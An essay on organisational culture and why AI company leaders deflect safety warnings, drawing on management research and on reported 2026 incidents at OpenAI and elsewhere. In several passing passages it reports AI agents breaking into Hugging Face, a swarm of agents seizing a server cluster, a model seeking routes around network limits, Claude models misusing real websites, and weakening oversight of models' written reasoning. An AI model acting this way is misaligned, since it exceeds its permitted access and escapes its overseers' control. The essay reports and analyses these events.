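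Argyris argued that these people had never learned how to learn from failure because they had rarely failed. They set themselves very high standards and were ashamed when they fell short. They were also good at arguing, so they could make a convincing case that the fault lay elsewhere. Most of them sincerely believed in openness to criticism. Argyris called this belief their espoused theory and the rules that governed their behaviour their theory-in-use. Those rules were to stay in control, win, suppress negative feelings and appear rational.

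The leaders of frontier developers resemble his consultants, and they have one more reason to discount critics. Many of them bet early that larger models would keep getting more capable, against the advice of respected researchers, and they were right. Someone with that history could reasonably give less weight to the next expert who says a plan won't work. But correctly predicting what a model will be able to do is poor evidence that someone can judge whether its test environment is secure.

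Argyris worked mainly from cases and transcripts of conversations. He didn't compare successful professionals with unsuccessful ones, who may be just as defensive. His theory is also hard to disprove, because people who believe it see a leader's denial of being defensive as further evidence for it.

### Experiments and surveys on managers

Fast, Burris and Bartel tested a related idea in two studies in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014). They expected managers who doubted their own competence to avoid suggestions from subordinates, because each suggestion implies that the manager has missed something. They used the term "managerial self-efficacy" for a manager's belief that they can meet the demands of the role.

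The first was a field study at a multinational oil and gas company. Managers with low self-efficacy asked for input less often than other managers, and their employees spoke up less. The second was an experiment in which participants played a manager. The researchers led some of them to feel less able to meet the demands of the job. Those participants asked for less input, gave a worse rating to an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to carry out the employee's idea. Measures of ego defensiveness accounted for the effect.

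The experiment is the stronger evidence for cause and effect, because the researchers set the level of confidence themselves. In the field study, managers might have lost confidence because their teams had stopped talking to them. However, the experiment's participants only imagined being managers, and no real product depended on their answers.

These results are in some tension with Argyris, who worried about people with a long record of success, whereas Fast and colleagues found the aversion in people who doubted themselves. They could both be right if success hides a fear of failing, which is what Argyris thought he saw in the consultants. But the two accounts differ on leaders who are successful and feel secure, whom Fast and colleagues would expect to welcome input. Outsiders can't use either theory to diagnose a particular chief executive, because public confidence is a poor guide to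 how secure someone feels.

Detert and Burris (2007) studied whether a manager's openness gets employees to talk in a chain of casual restaurants. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a summary of their paper, describes two studies. In the first, 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts answered questions about their general manager's behaviour, how safe they felt and how often they spoke up. The second followed 223 shift managers for ten months.

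Detert and Burris compared openness with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire people with a vision. In the first study, both were associated with more speaking up. In the second, which controlled for how much each shift manager had spoken up earlier, only openness still made a difference. This matters for companies with famous founders and grand missions, because staff can find a leader inspiring and still not tell them about a problem.

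The effects were small. Leadership behaviour explained an additional 6% of the variation in speaking up in the first study and 8% in the second, though the second figure fell to 2% when the researchers allowed for earlier speaking up. Detert and Burris thought these figures might be near the lower bound, because restaurant workers can take their skills to "the store down the street" and so depend less on one boss. AI researchers can also change employers easily, although unvested equity may keep some of them from leaving. A manager's openness had more effect on speaking up among shift managers whose bosses rated them as better performers, so a manager who is less open may miss the most valuable warnings.

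The first study relied entirely on crew members' reports about themselves and their managers, so it has the same weakness as the self-ratings from Edmondson's teams. The numbers are still a reason to be careful with the leader-centred view. If they hold at AI companies, replacing a closed manager with an open one would help, but other factors would explain most of the difference between outspoken and quiet employees.

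A warning's content also affects how managers receive it. Burris (2012), as summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, distinguishes challenging voice, which aims to change accepted practice, from supportive voice, which defends it. Safety warnings are nearly always challenging voice. Managers in the 281 restaurants Burris studied rated people who challenged practice as worse performers and were less likely to back their ideas.

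Who hears a warning also matters. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, studied 93 units at credit unions. Units did better when people took their ideas to the unit's leader, who could act on them, and worse when people took them to co-workers who couldn't. An internal chat channel busy with engineers' worries may therefore be a bad sign if they are telling each other because their boss won't listen. Alternatively, badly run units may simply give people more to complain about.

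### How one reaction becomes a norm

Schein, the psychologist whose three levels of culture appeared earlier, listed the main ways leaders teach assumptions. Employees watch what leaders pay attention to and measure, how they react in a crisis, what they spend money on, how they themselves behave, whom they reward, and whom they hire, promote and push out. He gave formal statements of values a supporting role.

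In a hypothetical case at an AI company, an engineer tells a vice-president that a test environment has a gap and asks for a two-week delay. The vice-president sighs, says the timing is terrible and asks whether the engineer is really sure. Nobody punishes the engineer, but the four colleagues in the meeting now expect such conversations to be unpleasant.

Each of the decisions that follow is defensible. The next week, the vice-president's regular review covers the launch schedule and the benchmark scores but not the gap. The engineer's manager notices which numbers come up and prepares those. When the team asks for another person to work on monitoring, the company gives the position to a product team with a deadline. At the end of the year, it promotes the person who shipped on time.

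By then the original conversation hardly matters. The vice-president has turned down no safety concerns since, but a new employee who finds a similar gap asks a colleague what to do, and the colleague says it's better to fix it quietly or wait until after the launch. The colleague means this as friendly advice about how the place works. If the launch goes well, the advice looks sound, and the vice-president, who now hears of fewer gaps, concludes that the test environments have improved.

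If the vice-president instead thanks the engineer in front of the others, moves the date and mentions the episode at the next all-hands meeting, four people learn that warnings are welcome. One good reaction probably will not undo a bad one, because employees have reason to suspect that the leader is insincere.

### Westrum's three cultures

Westrum sorted organisations by what they do with information, and above all by what happens to the person who brings bad news. He called the three types pathological, bureaucratic and generative. DORA's *Generative organizational culture* reproduces his scheme, which includes these contrasts:

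| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Power | Rules | Performance |
| What leaders do with bearers of bad news | Punish them | Neglect them | Train them |
| Contact between departments | Leaders discourage it | Leaders tolerate it | Leaders encourage it |
| Response to failure | Find a scapegoat | Seek justice | Inquire into the cause |
| Response to new ideas | Crush them | Treat them as a problem | Put them into practice |

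"Train" means that a generative organisation goes beyond tolerating people who bring bad news and teaches them to do it well, for example by showing engineers how to describe a risk before they have complete data. This training would help with a common belief among the employees Detert and Edmondson interviewed, that nobody should speak up without solid evidence and a full solution.

Westrum also ranked the ways people respond to a sign of trouble. In the worst response, they silence the messenger. In slightly better ones, they isolate the messenger so that nobody listens, or explain the problem away. Better organisations repair the reported fault, even better ones also look for the same fault elsewhere, and the best investigate why it arose. Repairing a fault and investigating its cause roughly correspond to Argyris's single-loop and double-loop learning.

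DORA, a Google research programme that studies software teams, has found that teams with a generative culture also tend to deliver software better. But it relies on surveys in which people describe both their culture and their results, and successful teams may just describe themselves more favourably. Westrum himself thought the link between culture and safety needed more study before anyone could treat it as established. His types are also too broad to describe a company of several thousand people, where one team could train the bearers of bad news and another could punish them.

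### Hacktron, Objective-See and OpenAI

Two groups of outside security researchers brought bad news to OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026, and their accounts describe in unusual detail how its leaders responded. Both accounts appear in an investigation by The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), published by The Straits Times, names the investigation's reporters as Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman.

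On 25 July three researchers from the security company Hacktron used a Claude model made by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to break into OpenAI's private code. They took over some employees' accounts in the process and left a harmless proposed code change as proof. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they then stopped and told OpenAI about the breach.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared chat channel that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to the Times report as reprinted by DT Next. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, said, "We just felt like they were angry at us." Stuckey later apologised. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 and publicly thanked the team.

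Stuckey may have had a reasonable point, since a security chief has good reason not to want strangers taking over employees' accounts. Companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and set limits on what those outsiders may do. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) explains that Hacktron entered through OpenAI's community forum, which the programme didn't cover, so it was paid only for the flaw in the sign-in system. But to object to the method, Stuckey would need to say where the researchers should have stopped, and his remarks that have become public instead express disappointment in the researchers for reporting what they found.

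OpenAI's handling of the flaws is easier to judge. It closed them within 14 hours of the report, which counts as a prompt repair on Westrum's ranking even though its first message was irritated. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI then searched for similar flaws. The main harm from a reaction like Stuckey's, if it did any, would be that the next researcher might take a discovery to a journalist first or sell it.

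The second group, the Objective-See Foundation, had nearly the opposite experience. The nonprofit, which studies the security of Apple's Mac computers, reported the flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app in September. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report stalled in the official bug bounty programme until he directly contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI. They were all responsive, and the company fixed the flaw. It paid Objective-See $500, which Wardle thought was low for such a serious flaw.

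OpenAI could also defend a slow start here. Infobae notes that the flaw was less dangerous than one that can be exploited remotely, because an attacker needed to already have malicious software on the victim's computer. Wardle would answer that exploiting it took only about a dozen lines of code.

This looks like the neglect that Westrum associated with bureaucratic organisations, and it doesn't fit the leader-centred view well, because the obstacle was the official channel and the report got around it through a senior leader. A researcher with no friends at OpenAI would presumably have waited longer. Wardle has since reported another problem, involving ChatGPT's connection to OpenAI's assistant Dots. OpenAI could learn about its channel by checking how far that report gets without personal contacts.

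OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every security report seriously and had acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers raised. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster". The 14-hour repair supports his first claim, but Wardle's account of the second case contradicts it.

Before OpenAI fired him in 2024, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that after he shared it with board members, the human resources department gave him a warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI said that his concerns didn't lead to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Only Aschenbrenner has described the conversation, but if his account is accurate, the department was discussing how he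 had raised the problem, a defensive response of the kind Argyris described.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. So attributing everything to the chief executive's personality would be too simple.

Brockman was also responsible for products, a job he took on in April 2026, and by July he was running the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Each time a security warning is right, a person who both judges warnings and is responsible for launches has to admit that one of his own launches should wait. Nothing public shows that this led Brockman to misjudge any particular warning, but Argyris's theory predicts that even a careful and honest person would have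 trouble in that position.

OpenAI has also changed the head of its Preparedness team several times:

- Aleksander Mądry led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning.
- Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and stepped down in the spring of 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change publicly at the time, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.
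- Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026. He held the role for about five months, until the reorganisation that TNW describes, and now works on AI that improves itself.

A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Another said they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it, because safety procedures were so compartmentalised.

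A head of preparedness needs standing to tell a more senior colleague that a model isn't ready, and five months is a very short time to build it. Frequent changes also mean a new head may not know which warnings the last one received. Still, nobody has shown that OpenAI moved any of the three because of a warning. Quiñonero Candela wrote cheerfully about returning to coding, and Scandinaro's new subject is arguably more important. OpenAI's explanation in 2025 was that it had brought safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group and given the group rotating leaders, to combine experience with fresh perspectives.

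In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had made safety staff report to a research leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. He also said the change would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in launch decisions.

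Chen could be right. A safety lead who sits beside the researchers can object while a plan is still easy to change, which embarrasses everyone less than an objection the night before a launch. But the safety lead may then report to the person whose plan they are challenging.

### What November 2023 taught OpenAI's staff

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned to the job within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he left OpenAI the following May.

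The directors had acted partly on complaints from inside the company. Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that two executives had gone to the board in October 2023 with screenshots and documents, and that some employees feared retaliation if they opposed Altman. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written the directors a long memo criticising Altman and sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

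An employee with doubts about Altman could have concluded that an engineer had little chance of challenging him successfully when even directors had failed. The board had the legal power to remove him as chief executive and used it, but he returned to the job and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Complaining to the board also looked less useful after Altman had shown that he could survive its attempt to remove him.

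Other employees probably drew a different lesson, because most of the staff had signed the letter demanding his return and saw the crisis as a successful challenge to people in authority. They thought, with some reason, that the directors had acted recklessly and explained themselves badly. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was about to arrange a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Since nearly everyone signed the letter, a signature doesn't reveal much about what an individual employee thought.

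OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. If that is correct, the crisis wasn't a case of a leader deflecting a safety warning. It could still have taught people that challenging Altman was dangerous, just as a justified dismissal can silence colleagues, but no survey has measured whether it did.

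### Leaders at other companies

There is much less evidence about the other frontier developers. OpenAI has had more departures, lawsuits and leaks than its rivals, so outsiders know more about its executives' lapses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up equity to keep his right to criticise the company, told the Times that other AI companies were not much better. He may be right, but there isn't enough public evidence to confirm it.

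In the clearest example from Anthropic, a leader accepted criticism. In 2024 a critic wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had made some departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that this was true in some cases, that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. He questioned the practice itself as well as correcting individual cases. But the criticism came shortly after OpenAI's scandal over similar agreements, when conceding the point was easier than defending the practice.

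Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. That August, employees told Time magazine that they had received no meaningful response from leadership. Leaders can have good reasons to reject such a request, so a refusal wouldn't show defensiveness, but failing to answer is closer to Westrum's "neglect".

Wardle found a flaw in the dictation feature of Meta's assistant, Muse, and Meta fixed it, but there is no account of how its executives reacted. A warning about Instagram is better documented. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders in 2021 about harm to teenagers on the platform, and told the US Senate in 2023 that Zuckerberg never replied.

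In the best-known case at xAI, which was about reputation, an engineer named Benjamin De Kraker posted a ranking of AI models in February 2025 that put the company's forthcoming Grok 3 below some competitors. He said that xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. Employees might well conclude that xAI doesn't welcome unflattering news about a model, although a company can reasonably object to staff rating its unreleased products in public.

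None of the cases from these four companies shows a senior leader responding to a specific warning that a frontier model was dangerous, so the cases can't support a ranking of the companies.

### Leaders who ask for caution

Leaders can also teach caution, and some have done so publicly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) summarises his argument.

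Pachocki identified a specific weakness in OpenAI's methods when he wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". An employee who wants to make the same point in a meeting can now quote the chief scientist, which must make it easier to say.

The essay also gives what Pachocki thought was the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, which is the need to build defences against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, since it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. Pachocki himself wrote that the need for defences must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even so, a manager who wanted to reject a request for delay could cite the essay as easily as the person making the request.

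Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), announcing that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. In Schein's terms, the delay carries more weight than an essay because employees can see a schedule change.

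A cautious leader isn't necessarily open to challenge, though. Amodei and Pachocki chose their own subjects and timing. Deciding to slow down can even strengthen a leader's sense of being responsible, which may make it harder to accept that a particular safeguard doesn't work. A leader changing course because a subordinate objected is better evidence of openness. In late September, OpenAI said it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of security concerns its researchers had raised. That decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI's leaders always deflect warnings. But a few days later the company fired three outspoken safety researchers, so staff had two very different events to learn from.

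### Defensiveness or disagreement?

Leaders have to reject most of the warnings they receive. As an invented example, if executives receive 100 warnings in a year, only ten of which are correct, and judge each warning rightly 80% of the time, they would act on eight correct warnings and 18 false ones and reject the other 74. The 74 employees who gave those warnings would be disappointed, and after an accident a journalist could probably find one of the two who had been right. A rejected warning is therefore weak evidence of defensiveness, even when it turns out to have been correct.

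The content of a leader's reply is more informative. A leader who disagrees for good reasons can restate the warning in terms the person who raised it would recognise, say which part is wrong, and say what evidence would change the decision. For example, the leader might reply that the monitor already covers that case and show the log. A deadline may be a good reason to accept a risk, but it isn't evidence about whether the risk exists. Remarks about the messenger's tone, loyalty or methods may also be fair if the leader answers the warning as well.

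It also helps to compare warnings that rest on similar evidence but would be more or less expensive to act on. Someone reasoning well will want more evidence before an expensive delay than before a cheap repair, because acting on a false alarm would waste more money. But they should judge the evidence itself the same way in both cases. If executives accept a preliminary test result when it clears a model for release, but call an equally preliminary result unconvincing when it would delay a release, they are probably protecting the schedule.

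Companies could make such comparisons possible by recording each serious warning when it arrives, along with the decision, the reason and a review date. They have to do this before anyone knows the outcome, because an accident can change what people remember. Someone other than the decision-maker should read a sample of the records, including warnings about problems that never occurred. But leaders who dislike challenge won't want to keep these records, and their lawyers may advise them not to.

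## The view that speed, secrecy and liability outweigh culture

Some people think deadlines, secrecy and legal liability matter more than the courage of employees or the character of leaders. A leader who believes a warning may still have a launch date to meet. A colleague who could make sense of the warning may not have permission to see it. Written warnings may also become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might advise it not to keep records of them even if its leaders welcomed criticism.

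If this view is right, training managers to listen would achieve little. Better remedies would be rules that bind every competitor and laws that make it less risky to put a warning in writing.

### How an open leader could reject a correct warning

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer warns that a new model needs another month of testing. The delay would cost the company $100 million and lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would do $50 billion of damage, the delay is worth 1% of that, or $500 million, to society. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, its owners have only $5 billion to lose, so the delay is worth just $50 million to them. A chief executive who served only the owners could therefore launch on time even after welcoming the warning and fully believing it.

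Competition makes the delay look even less worthwhile, because if a rival is about to release a similar model, waiting removes less of the danger and loses more customers. According to NYU's *What Went Wrong*, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the NYU professor Justin Cappos described as "the fundamental dilemma" that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally.

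Real executives care about more than their owners' money, and a disaster would also drive away customers. Still, an open leader can reject a correct warning without being defensive.

### Speed and the edge of safe operation

Most decisions that trade safety for speed are much smaller than this one. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents, explained how these small decisions add up. He described work as taking place within three boundaries. The company fails financially beyond one, the staff have more work than they will accept beyond another, and an accident can happen beyond the third.

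Managers ask for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overload. People also vary how they do their jobs from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Under steady pressure from both managers and staff, the variations that save time or money tend to last, so the work gradually moves towards the boundary where accidents happen.

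Safety systems can hide this migration. A well-designed plant has several layers of protection, so skipping one has no visible effect. How close one team is to an accident also depends on which layers other teams have skipped. Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. People in separate departments had each tried to save money when making decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths and schedules, and none could easily see how the decisions combined.

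An AI company could drift in the same way. If it shortened a two-week test by a tenth before each of seven launches, the test would end up shorter than a week, although nobody had decided to halve it. A group can also come to accept shortcuts as normal because no disaster follows, which sociologists call normalisation of deviance.

Rasmussen thought campaigns for safety culture could counter the pressure from cost and workload, but only while somebody kept them up, because that pressure never stops. He had more hope for making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting people practise recovering near it. If a company only widens the safety margin, people tend to use it up. His advice is hard for AI companies to follow, because nobody can calculate how capable a model must be before it escapes a particular test environment, the way a naval architect can calculate how much load makes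 a ferry unstable.

Rasmussen's model has a weakness too. It predicts which way companies will drift under pressure, but not how fast. Because he developed it largely by studying accidents, it doesn't show how many companies felt the same pressure but changed course before an accident.

### How fast OpenAI works

Former employees describe strong pressure at OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that the company had tripled its workforce to more than 3,000 within a year and that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly". The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* reports that French-Owen's team built Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks. A product built that quickly isn't necessarily unsafe, and French-Owen also wrote that many of his colleagues worked on safety.

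More direct evidence comes from David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for about three and a half years and was one of the people who wrote its Preparedness Framework. That experience gave him more standing than most to ask for change. After leaving in 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

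According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), Robinson also said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift in thinking, but the pace made that next to impossible. This fits the claim that speed can stop even a willing employee. But Robinson blamed the culture and thought Silicon Valley needed more humility. A company may move fast because its rivals do or because its founders prefer it, and a former employee can't easily tell how much each contributes.

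OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered another explanation two days after the Hugging Face disclosure became widely known. He told journalists in New York that the break-in was partly "indicative of just the moment that we're in", and suggested that companies struggled to measure everything their models could do because the models were becoming so capable (Forlini, 2026). He may be right, but that difficulty gives companies more reason to test slowly.

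Employees had similar worries before any of these incidents. In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee complained of a "lax approach to safety" that came from not wanting to slow down, and another thought their lab couldn't contain the system it expected to build. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, adds that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they went public.

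Gladstone did not name the employees or their companies, so outsiders cannot check the complaints or tell how common they were. The complaints do show that some staff blamed incentives well before 2026.

### Secrecy

Companies often limit information to the people who need it for their work, and AI companies have good reason to do so. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has stolen the model, and someone can reveal a valuable training method in a single conversation. According to the Gladstone report, many technical staff privately thought that security at frontier developers couldn't stop a sustained theft campaign by a skilled attacker. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made much the same complaint about OpenAI in his memo.

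These limits can also keep teams from combining facts that together would be a warning. For example, a research team might notice that a new model looks for other routes when it can't reach a website, while a security team might know that one server in the test environment has an unpatched flaw. Neither fact would alarm the team that knows it, but anyone who knew both would stop the test.

Secrecy rules could stop many warnings from being pieced together. Suppose a company has ten teams and lets each discuss confidential work with two others. Ten teams form 45 possible pairs, and only ten of those pairs may talk. If two random teams each see half of a problem, there is a 22% chance that they are allowed to compare notes. An executive with access to all the work could connect the halves, but only if both teams thought their half worth reporting.

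A company could reduce the damage by hiding its methods but sharing its findings about danger. The research team could tell everyone that its model looks for ways around network limits without revealing how it trained the model. This wouldn't work when the method itself is dangerous, as with the technique that reportedly hid more of Astra's reasoning. To explain that risk to outsiders, staff would have had to describe one of the company's most valuable secrets.

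Secrecy also limits what outside investigators can learn. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI reported that a swarm of its agents had taken control of a whole cluster of research servers after the Hugging Face break-in, but didn't let the investigators examine that event. The newsletter's author, who campaigns to stop the race to build such systems, considered this takeover the most worrying event of all. Without the investigators' findings, outsiders have little evidence to check that judgement against.

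Some former employees say OpenAI has also held back research. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. Tom Cunningham, an economist, told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was becoming an "advocacy arm" for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, dismissed such claims in an internal memo, according to Windows Central's summary of a WIRED report. These complaints are about general research, which a company can delay without hiding any specific danger.

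Sometimes the people a company has harmed also want secrecy. In October 2026 Anthropic described several cases in which its Claude models had misused real websites, but it withheld the names of most of the organisations affected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the organisations had asked for this and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The company gave less detail about each case for the same reason, so other developers had less to learn from.

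### Liability and what people write down

Someone who sues a company for negligence usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. American courts let plaintiffs demand internal emails and chat logs before trial, and an engineer's email predicting the accident is close to ideal evidence.

California law gives companies a further incentive to keep warnings from senior staff. Under the state's Civil Code, a court can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish as well as compensate, against a company that consciously disregarded people's safety, but generally only if an officer, director or other senior decision-maker was responsible. A warning that stops with a junior manager may therefore cost the company less in court than one that reaches a vice-president. Under safety frameworks, staff are expected to send serious warnings upwards, but a lawyer concerned only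 with lawsuits might prefer that they did not.

O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* gives an example of how managers respond to unwelcome discoveries. In 1977, its author was an intern in the pay-phone group at Bell Labs when a colleague worked out how to count the money people had put in for calls that didn't go through. The manager immediately told the group, "This conversation never happened." The company owed that money to callers it couldn't trace, and in most states unclaimed money goes to the state. If regulators had learned that the company could calculate the debt, they might have made it pay.

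The manager wasn't hiding a danger, and the story is one person's memory of a meeting long ago. Google provides better evidence that a large company can teach such habits. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta wrote in an antitrust case that Google had trained its employees "not to create 'bad' evidence". No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has told staff to keep safety warnings out of writing, but lawyers who gave this advice about competition have probably thought of giving it about safety.

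Employees who expect a lawsuit could raise a problem by phone, call a danger a "possible issue", or copy in a lawyer to try to keep the message confidential. Each precaution weakens the warning. Colleagues can't forward a phone call, for example, and a new head of safety can't look it up.

Disclosing an incident can also bring a lawsuit. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued the company. OpenAI's spokesman called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

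Liability also gives companies a reason to act on warnings. In the invented calculation above, a company that had to pay the full $50 billion would value the delay at $500 million and accept the delay. Ignorance isn't a reliable defence, because a court can find that a company should have known. A record showing that a company had received a warning, investigated it and fixed the fault would probably help it at trial. So it would be a mistake to conclude that AI companies should face less liability.

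A narrower change could protect written warnings while keeping the company's duty to act on them. American federal courts don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Warnings that employees write before an accident have no comparable general protection.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who over several days had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged leaders to tell Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI closed the account.

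On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the shooting.

The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the debate. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral and banned the account. A spokeswoman said Van Rootselaar's activity hadn't met the company's threshold for telling police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

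It is much less clear who made the decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that for this claim the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the lawsuit doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's account. Other plaintiffs say Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

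If the Journal is right, employees noticed the danger and their warnings reached company leaders, but OpenAI still didn't alert the police for almost eight months. No launch depended on the decision, so pressure to release quickly doesn't explain it. The plaintiffs say OpenAI was protecting its reputation, but they haven't published evidence of that motive. OpenAI says it was weighing the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

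Privacy is a serious reason not to report users to the police. Millions of people tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else, and some write violent fiction. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argued against simply lowering the threshold for reporting. But OpenAI had set its threshold very high. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises another Journal report, gives a figure of 15 to 30 referrals a year. With hundreds of millions of users, that is less than one for every five million people. Some staff wanted more referrals, while the legal team argued for privacy.

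The law didn't clearly dictate OpenAI's decision, either. Its privacy policy for Canadian users allowed the company to give personal data to authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

OpenAI has since changed its rules. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may plan violence without mentioning the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary (2026) also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had found a second account belonging to Van Rootselaar only after police released her name.

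O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have referred the first account to police. She also wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the shooting. If it did, reviewing old bans under the new rules might have identified the account in time. A company that changes what it treats as a danger sign needs to review cases it has already closed.

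Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told the town in April he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't alerted the authorities. Victims' families began suing within days, and by the time British Columbia filed its case there were 37 other lawsuits in the United States. The plaintiffs use the employees' review as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. A company that had never read the messages would have left no such record, although the plaintiffs could still have argued that it should have read them.

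Other companies could respond by telling police more, or by reviewing fewer conversations and writing less about them. OpenAI's public response so far has been to tell police more. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the shooter's chat history to the police but refused to share it with the provincial government, which still wants it.

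### The false tip in Philadelphia

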